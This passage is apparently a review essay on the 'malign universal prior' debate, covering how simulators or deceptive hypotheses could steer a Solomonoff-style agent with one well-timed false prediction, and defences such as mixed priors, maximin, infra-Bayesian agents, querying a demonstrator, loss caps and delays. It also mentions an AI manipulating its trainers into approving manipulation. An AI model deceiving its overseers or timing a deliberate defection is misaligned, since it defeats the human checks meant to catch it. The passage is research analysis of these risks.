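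The simulators' program specifies their universe, which Steiner assumes is about as complex as ours, and includes a code that picks out the agent from everyone who uses the universal prior. If only one person in our universe ever uses it, this code takes little more than the few hundred bits that specify our universe, and the simulators' program is shorter than the plain one by tens of millions of bits. If every similar observer uses the prior, the simulators' code is as long as the plain program's, and their program is longer overall because it must also specify their own universe. Steiner concluded, to his surprise, that the prior is malign for the first person to use it on a crucial decision. He gave the post as a whole a confidence of about 85%.

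One commenter doubted that a simple universe could provide enough computing power. Steiner replied that a short program can run every possible program by running the first for one step, then the first two for one step each, then the first three, and so on. Given enough time, this procedure is certain to run any given program for any number of steps. But the commenter pointed out that it is extremely slow, and that the simulators have to finish their calculations before the program reads their message.

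A critic who debated the argument with Christiano put the simulators' program at 96 bits: 18 for agents to emerge, 18 for the program not to have started printing before then, 40 for a good guess about which part of the simulators' universe the program reads, 15 for the simulators' decision to imitate data that matter to decision-makers, and 5 for their decision to deceive. The critic thought a program could instead make the correction directly, by giving extra weight to data that matter to decision-makers, in about 30 bits. The universal prior would then include this correction and give it more weight than the simulators, by 66 bits. These estimates are very uncertain, and the critic's range for the 40-bit item alone ran from 18 to 150.

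The critic thought this guess was the weak point, because the simulators can't observe how a program reads their universe. Christiano replied that wrong guesses do little harm, because if a program reads the wrong place, its output won't match the agent's data and the agent will eliminate it. The simulators can also write in many places at once. As an example, he supposed that it takes 1,000 bits to specify a particular camera on Earth, but only 600 to specify the highest-energy events in a universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. He thought the comparison clearly favoured the simulators.

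### Whether the simulators could find their target

The simulators live in a universe that a computer can run, and no computer can calculate the universal prior. A LessWrong writer known as nostalgebraist concludes that they can't simulate anyone who really uses it. They would have to look for people who use a practical substitute. If the substitute works by running the simulators' own universe, their simulation of it will always lag behind reality, so by the time they see someone read their message, it will be far too late to write it. A practical substitute would also favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate whole galaxies before anyone writes a message is very slow. So the simulators can influence the universal prior but can't predict how people use it, and their program is too slow to influence the faster methods whose use they can predict.

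A commenter replied that the simulators may not need a detailed simulation, just as an expert who advises a government alongside nine others can guess how it will decide whom to trust without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist answered that the simulators' approximation of the prior would contain other people's approximations, which would contain still rougher ones, and that small errors might change the result completely. The commenter responded with the example of chess programs that play well even if they treat moves far ahead as random.

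Another participant argued that if the simulators' message depends on a prediction that depends on the message, perhaps only random noise will get through. The commenter thought a consistent prediction could still narrow 2^100 possible actions down to two, which would convey 99 bits. They agreed that settling the question would take a formal model, which nobody provided.

Steiner gets round the problem by supposing that someone in our universe finds a device that calculates the universal prior exactly. The simulators then only have to run our universe until someone is about to ask the device a question. They can follow every possible answer, though each bit of the answer halves the weight of their predictions in the prior. The plain program loses just as much weight, because it can't predict the device either. Steiner thinks the malign prior is no big deal because we have no such device.

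Some of Wyeth's obstacles affect the length of the simulators' program. If life develops very late in their universe, it may take too many bits to point to the right time. The program could avoid the wait by including a description of intelligence, but then the plain program could use the same description to find the agent. Our universe also has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators must run many more simulations to include it. Simulators with different aims may fail to coordinate, because none of them can calculate the prior they are trying to influence.

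In reply to the worry about late times, Xu points out that some very large numbers have very short descriptions. The simulators may not need to be very keen on the project either. Christiano points out that if a civilisation had only a 1% chance of attempting it, the program's weight would fall by less than 7 bits. These replies make the obstacles smaller, but nobody has shown that the simulators' total description length is less than the plain program's.

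### How long the deception could last

Solomonoff's convergence bound limits how much any simulators could achieve. Another reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a program that keeps making false predictions must lose its weight. But the bound's proof assumes that the data come from a computable process, and a world that contains the agent and responds to its predictions isn't computable, because the agent isn't. The reviewer thinks the malign prior is a symptom of this gap and will stop being a problem once someone has a good theory of agents that are part of their world.

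Christiano replied that simulators may need only one false prediction, if it concerns a decision whose results the agent can't check or recover from. Suppose the agent favors the simulators' program over the plain one by 1,024 to 1, and the simulators' program predicts with certainty that a dangerous plan will succeed. If the plan fails, the agent loses about 10 bits, as the dam forecaster did, and eliminates the program, but only after carrying out the plan.

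According to Wyeth's counting argument, important moments must become rare, but it may take a long time for this to help the agent. There are about 2 billion descriptions of 30 bits or fewer, enough to give every second of 68 years its own description.

If our universe is computable and its course doesn't depend on the agent's predictions, Dai's trick of restarting the copies from the present can't keep the simulators' weight up forever. A program has to specify which restart it reads from, and the weights of all possible restarts add up to a finite total. As time passes, the agent rules out the earlier restarts, and the later ones' share of that total shrinks towards zero.

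But the plain program's length sets the limit on the agent's mistakes. If that program is 10^8 bits long, as Steiner's figures suggest, the bound would allow the agent to give interference a 50% chance at 100 million moments when none occurs. At one such moment a day, the agent could keep making this mistake for more than 270,000 years.

None of these estimates apply directly to a machine that someone could build. Christiano thinks the malign universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because the problem requires an agent far weaker than the beings its hypotheses describe. He thinks that training a neural network also implicitly relies on a bad prior, but that it is unclear how serious this is in practice. Steiner doubts the connection, because ordinary training methods can't be influenced by universes they lack the computing power to simulate.

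A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests studying a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time. Its total error has a bound much like the original's. Another commenter objects that the time limit would usually rule out a full simulation of our universe, and that the best remaining program might be a predictor with goals of its own. Such a predictor could wait any length of time before making a deliberate mistake and still stay within the bound. The objector offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules this out.

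## Defences and what they cost

Some protections address only one kind of trap. These include refusing every offer from simulators, weighting probabilities by the stakes, capping utility and forcing an agent to explore. For more general protection, builders can give the agent a better prior or several priors at once, restrict what it does on its own in case its prior is wrong, or let it change its prior later.

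### A better prior from the start

Christiano proposes replacing the universal prior with one so good that no being inside its hypotheses could predict better than the system itself. A program that predicts the data through such a being would then be longer than one that predicts it directly, but no more accurate, so the direct program would get more weight.

A partial correction can be enough. In the earlier example, the simulators' program took 490 bits and the plain one 500, and the simulators had saved 70 bits by considering only decision-makers worth influencing. If the builders recover 30 of those bits for the plain program, it shrinks to 470 bits and is favoured by about a million to 1. If they recover only 5, the simulators' program is still favoured by 32 to 1.

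Two commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about keeping a learning system from adopting a model with goals of its own, disagree about how dangerous gaps are in a prior that people write down. One fears that an attacker could exploit any gap, such as a failure to account for what an observer can infer from its own existence, or a bad choice of programming language. The other thinks most gaps are harmless, because attackers who evolved in a universe that the prior's bias favours will probably share that bias and target universes like their own, which gives them little advantage over the true hypothesis.

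The first commenter would prefer a system that reasons as well as its possible attackers, so that if they notice that some decisions matter more than others, it does too. Such a system is much harder to specify than a prior. Putnam's argument implies that every computable prior predicts some sequences worse than another computable prior does. Christiano therefore asks only for a prior as good as the system's learning process allows.

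Because Left and Right look the same to the agent, better prediction also can't determine the odds between them. The builders have to choose those odds on other grounds.

### Adding a rival prior

Builders who can't decide between two priors can mix them:

mixture = 0.9 × old prior + 0.1 × rival

The mixture gives every sequence of observations at least 90% of the probability that the old prior gave it. If the rival turns out to be useless, the agent's lifetime log loss therefore rises by at most log2(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The mixture also gives every hypothesis at least a tenth of the weight that the rival gives it. Other shares give more or less protection:

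| Share given to the rival | Most the mixture can cost | Most it can underrate a hypothesis, relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 bits | a factor of 100 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | a factor of 10 |
| 50% | 1 bit | a factor of 2 |

The agent that was wrong about the box of coins gave a two-headed coin a probability of 1 in 1,001. If its builders give 10% of the weight to a rival prior that puts even odds on a two-headed coin, that probability rises to 5.1%, or odds of about 1 to 19. Five heads, rather than ten, are then enough for the agent to think the coin is more likely two-headed than not, and its lifetime excess loss falls from 9.97 bits to 4.3. The universal prior already contains every computable rival, but a rival that takes 30 bits to specify gets only about a billionth of the weight.

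Mixing helps much less against the simulators' offer, where the correct odds of being a copy were 1 to 1,000 and the agent gave even odds. If 10% of its prior goes to a rival with the correct odds, the agent's odds fall only to about 0.82 to 1. The lowest reward for which it will give up its universe rises from 10 to 12.2, when it should be 10,000, so the agent still accepts 15. Mixing rescues a hypothesis that had too little weight in the old prior, but it removes only 10% of any excess weight.

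A rival prior can also introduce a new error. Suppose the old prior put the odds that the agent is a copy at 1 to a million, and the rival puts them at 1 to 1. The mixture's odds are about 1 to 19, which cuts the price of the agent's universe from 10 million to 190. The 0.15-bit limit still holds because it applies to forecasts, and the copy and the original see the same things.

### Choosing by the worst case

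An agent can instead keep several priors separate. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg, 2013) describes a school that replaces the single prior with a convex set, one that includes every average of its members. The agent updates each member by Bayes' rule, but Kyburg reports that there is no consensus on how it should then decide. The leading candidate, Isaac Levi's rule, permits any act that is best under at least one member of the set. If the agent's odds of being a copy ranged across the set from 1 to 1,000 up to even, Levi's rule would permit it either to refuse the simulators' 15 or to accept it.

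Under the stricter maximin rule, the agent finds each act's lowest expected value across the priors in the set, then chooses the act whose lowest value is highest. With the same set, complying is worth at least 0.015 and refusing at least 5, so the agent refuses. But if its builders extend the set to odds of 1,000 to 1 to be careful, refusing is worth only 0.01 in the worst case, while complying is still worth at least 0.015, so the agent complies and gives up its universe. The builders have to decide where the set ends, which is as hard as choosing a prior.

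Maximin can also stop an agent from learning. Trying the unknown slot machine looked good at even odds and bad at 1,000 to 1 against it. An agent whose set of priors includes both will judge the trial by the worse odds, so it won't try the machine and will never get the one observation that would shrink the set.

An agent that guards against the worst case may have reason to ignore evidence even when it arrives. Suppose it has to guess the colour of a ball that has a 60% chance of being red, with help from a witness. If the agent's set of hypotheses includes both a reliable witness and a reliably wrong one, following the witness could make its guess reliably wrong, while always guessing red is right 60% of the time, however reliable the witness is. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) includes a proof that, in a case like this, the rule with the smallest worst-case expected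 loss ignores the observation.

Someone can exploit an agent that updates each of its priors separately and then recalculates the worst case. For example, suppose a bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent holds a ticket that pays $90 if the next ball is red or yellow. Its expected value is $30 in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls. The same ticket on blue or yellow has an expected value of $60 whatever the proportion, so the agent pays $10 to swap.

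If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay and the agent has wasted $10. If it isn't, someone says so before showing the colour. The agent's new ticket now pays only on blue, which might be impossible, while the old one pays on red, which has at least a one-third chance. So the agent pays another $10 to swap back, and has spent $20 to end up with its original ticket. Philosophers call a series of trades over time that is certain to lose money a diachronic Dutch book.

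Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor set out the theory of infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Its update rule is meant to prevent such reversals. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent keeps the value of outcomes it has ruled out, adding it to each member of the set as a fixed amount. In the example, the agent keeps counting the $90 that either ticket would have paid on yellow. The blue-or-yellow ticket is then still worth $60 however many balls are yellow, so the agent has no reason to swap back. As with UDT, outcomes that the agent has ruled out still affect its choices.

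Infra-Bayesian theory is mainly meant for cases where the agent's prior gives the truth no weight. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, so the agent can use it without having a complete and correct description of the world. Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the situation doesn't change from one choice to the next. They report that its worst shortfall from the best possible result was smaller than that of classical learners, but these problems are much simpler than comparing possible universes.

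### Asking before acting

If someone reliable is available, the agent can ask them when its hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that does this while imitating a human demonstrator. The learner keeps a posterior over models of what the demonstrator would do, and considers every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models at least as likely. It takes each possible act with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator. Suppose one model gives a 90% probability that the demonstrator would turn left and 10% that they would turn right, and another gives 60% and 40%. The learner turns left with 60% probability, turns right with 10%, and asks with the remaining 30%.

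This helps with hypotheses that differ only after some date. Suppose the learner stands in for the keeper of a dam. A model with a weight of 1/1,024 has always made the same predictions as the others, but now it predicts that the keeper would certainly open the gates, while the rest predict that the keeper would certainly leave them shut. If α is 1/10,000, this model counts as a leading one. The lowest probability that the leading models give to each act is then zero, so the learner asks one question instead of making an error that would have destroyed the dam.

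The main theorem on questions says that, whatever the environment,

expected total of (chance of asking)³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible acts and w is the prior weight of the true model. The total is finite, so questions must become rarer, though they need never stop. A second theorem says that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. To make this 99.9%, the builders have to set α to w/1,000, and the bound on questions then grows as 1/w⁴. If the prior gives the truth 1,000 times too little weight, the bound rises about a trillionfold. The same error adds only 10 bits to an ordinary forecaster's lifetime loss.

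In a small test, the learner replaced a travel agent who chooses restaurants for fussy clients, and it asked far fewer questions than its bound allows. It had about half a million models, and α was 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. If each model started with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50 questions. The test shows that the learner can need relatively few questions when the models are simple and none of them is deceptive.

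A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the work, describes a much harder case. There are N equally likely hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On every decision but one, a single false hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. On the remaining decision, all the false hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic act, and only the true one disagrees. The agent can't tell whether the hypothesis that disagrees is the true one, so it has to ask every time. It therefore asks N questions, or 1/w, and an error factor of 1,000 makes that number 1,000 times larger.

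Another participant sketches a better method for deterministic hypotheses and yes-or-no choices. It assumes that the truth has a weight of at least δ and that all the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The agent acts without asking if the hypotheses on one side outweigh the others by more than ε, because malign hypotheses alone couldn't have tipped the balance, or if no surviving hypothesis disagrees. At first, each question eliminates about half the remaining weight. Later, each eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. So

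number of questions ≈ log2(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε and δ are both 1%, the number of questions is about 8. If the prior gives the truth 1,000 times too little weight, δ falls to 0.001% and the number rises to about 1,007.

The commenter who raised the hard case accepts this sketch but thinks ε/δ could easily be 2^100 or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, a malign one might well be 100 bits shorter than the honest one. One of the paper's defenders expects the honest model to be shorter, because a deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to deceive, and the part that works out the truth should be shorter on its own. The commenter replies that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, as when it generates another program and runs it. The dispute over the universal prior depends on the same unsettled comparison of program lengths. The defender also argues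 that some moments are much better for deception than others, and that if many malign models choose the same moment, a single question exposes them all.

Asking also requires a demonstrator who is available in time and knows the answer. The participant's method may multiply the computation needed by ε/δ, because the agent has to run many hypotheses instead of one. If many systems rely on the method, they might all stop to ask at once. Cohen and colleagues add that the true model has to be among the hypotheses, and that setting α requires an estimate of that model's weight, for which they can offer no general guidance. If the estimate is too low, the agent asks more questions, and if it is too high, the agent may drop the true model from its leading models without warning.

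### Caps and delays

Capping what an agent can lose is cruder, but it doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The agent that gave an event a probability of 1/1,001 was willing to sell, for $1,000, a ticket that paid $1,001,000 if the event happened. If the event's true probability was 1/2, the agent's expected loss was $499,500. If its builders limit its possible loss to $10,000, the largest ticket it can sell at the same odds pays $10,010 and sells for $10, which reduces the expected loss to $4,995.

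The cap reduces good trades by the same proportion as bad ones. Suppose the agent is right about the event, and a buyer offers it $2,000 for the full ticket, for an expected profit of $1,000. A cap that cuts the ticket to a hundredth of its size reduces that profit to $10. Builders who don't know whether the agent's odds are right can't reduce the losses without reducing the profits.

A cap also turns the earlier lifetime limit of 13.8 units into a dollar amount, because a unit is the most that one decision can cost. With a cap of $10,000, the limit is $138,000. The limit holds only if the agent sees the results and learns from them. Someone who buys 100 small tickets on the same event before anyone knows the outcome can get around a cap on single trades, so the cap has to cover everything that depends on that event.

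Delay gives the agent time to find out whether it is right. Suppose a rule forbids it from irreversibly committing more than a hundredth of the universe until the other party has kept a promise. The agent that received the simulators' offer would give up 0.1 out of 10, see no reward, conclude that it was the original and keep the other 9.9. If the simulators insisted on having everything first, the agent would refuse. The rule would also block deals with honest partners who need everything at once.

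The test must be one that a cheat would fail. The enemy who posed as a good adviser would pass every low-stakes test, though a cap would still limit the damage from the final lie. Delay also doesn't help against the simulators, who used their threat to take the agent's universe a tenth at a time without breaking a promise. A cap of one-tenth on the total would stop the agent after the first day, with a loss of 1, but if the threat is real, the cap brings on the punishment.

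An agent that maximises expected value has a reason to remove such rules, because by its own probability estimates they only prevent good trades. The builders therefore have to stop it from changing the rules or passing the trades to another machine that has no cap.

### Changing the prior on reflection

The commenter who argued with Wyeth in 2025 thought a real superintelligence would escape because its prior wouldn't be fixed. People often change their starting assumptions after a calculation gives an absurd result. The blogger dynomight defends this practice in *good if make prior after data instead of before*, using an example about aliens. Suppose you start with a 50% chance that there are aliens on Earth. The evidence is strange sightings and blurry videos but never a clear picture, and all of this seems about equally hard to explain with or without aliens. Bayes' rule then leaves you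 at about 50%, which dynomight considers insane.

The cure is to divide the possibilities more finely:

| Possibility | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people don't imagine sightings | 41% | about 0 |
| No aliens, and people do imagine sightings | 9% | 90% |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | about 0 |
| Aliens who allow only blurry videos | 1% | 10% |

The prior probability of aliens is still 50%, but the posterior is now 10%. dynomight argues that nobody can list every possibility in advance, and that nobody could have known blurry videos would matter. So people should use the evidence to see which categories they need, then ask how likely each would have seemed before they saw that evidence.

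A critic in the comments points out that the likelihood ratio has changed from even to 9 to 1 against aliens, while the prior has stayed the same, and worries about counting the evidence twice. The coin example shows how this could happen. An agent that starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a coin is two-headed and sees ten heads should end at 1,024 to 1,000. If it treats that result as a new prior and counts the same ten heads again, it ends at about 1,049 to 1. If it remembers that half the coins in the box have two heads, it can correct its prior to even odds, count the heads once and end at 1,024 to 1. The two results are nearly the same, but only the second agent has a reason for its revision apart from the heads. If the box had held one two-headed coin for every 1,000 fair ones, the first agent's original prior would have been right, and counting the heads twice would have made its final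 odds about 1,000 times too high.

dynomight's question about what you would have thought beforehand is supposed to prevent this, but it relies on honest introspection. Someone who believes in aliens could swap the 9% and the 1% and arrive at 90%. The critic recommends splitting the data, using one part to choose the model and the rest to update it. If the agent uses three of its ten heads to rethink its prior, it has 7 bits of evidence left instead of 10. The critic also mentions averaging the old model with the new one, which is mixing again.

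Another objection is that a bettor who knows how the agent will revise can make a diachronic Dutch book. Suppose the bettor knows that the agent starts at 1 to 1,000 but will correct its prior to even odds if it sees ten heads. Before the tosses, the bettor makes two trades, each fair by the agent's odds:

1. It pays $50.59 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin has two heads, and gets a full refund unless the first ten tosses are all heads.
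2. It sells the agent, for 5 cents, a ticket worth $25 if the first ten tosses are all heads.

If a tail comes up, the bettor keeps the 5 cents. If all ten tosses are heads, the agent revises its prior and will buy back the first ticket for $99.90. The bettor gains $49.31 on that ticket, pays out $25 and is about $24 ahead, so the agent loses either way.

Revising the prior can expose the agent to a sure loss, but refusing to revise can lose it more. An agent that kept its old prior would be consistent, but after ten heads it would sell a ticket for $50.59 that was worth $99.90 to anyone who knew about the box. The sure loss also depends on the bettor knowing in advance which revision the agent will make. If the agent also knows which revision it will make, it has no reason to wait and can correct its prior before it trades.

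In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski says that an agent able to predict exactly how it will respond to an observation should respond as Bayes' rule requires. But an agent that never imagined the situation vividly enough may be surprised by its own response, and he doesn't consider that irrational. Its present probabilities then only need to match its later ones on average. A bettor who can't predict the direction of the revision can't guarantee a profit.

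Demski also considers which revisions an agent should accept. Under the reflection principle, an agent should trust all its future opinions, but people rightly don't trust the opinions they will have when drunk, or what they will remember next year about yesterday's lunch. An AI that trusted every later opinion could manipulate the people who train it into approving of the manipulation. Demski wants an agent to trust only the opinions it expects to reach by legitimate reasoning. His signs of legitimacy include priors that people justifiably endorse, fair treatment of many hypotheses, and the absence of any motive to reach a particular conclusion. He assumes that no simple formula fully captures legitimacy, so people and AI systems would have to improve their understanding of it together. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* objects that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which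 could lead to different final views.

If an agent's odds between Left and Right come from a quirk of its programming language, this kind of reflection can correct them, though no observation will. But an agent that can change its prior by reasoning can also be persuaded to adopt a bad one. Another commenter warns that logical reasoning can be malign just as a prior can, because an agent that works out what others would say may come across arguments designed to influence it. The mail-order swindler had to send 1,024 first letters to make one reader 1,000 times more confident, but a good enough argument could do the same with a single letter.
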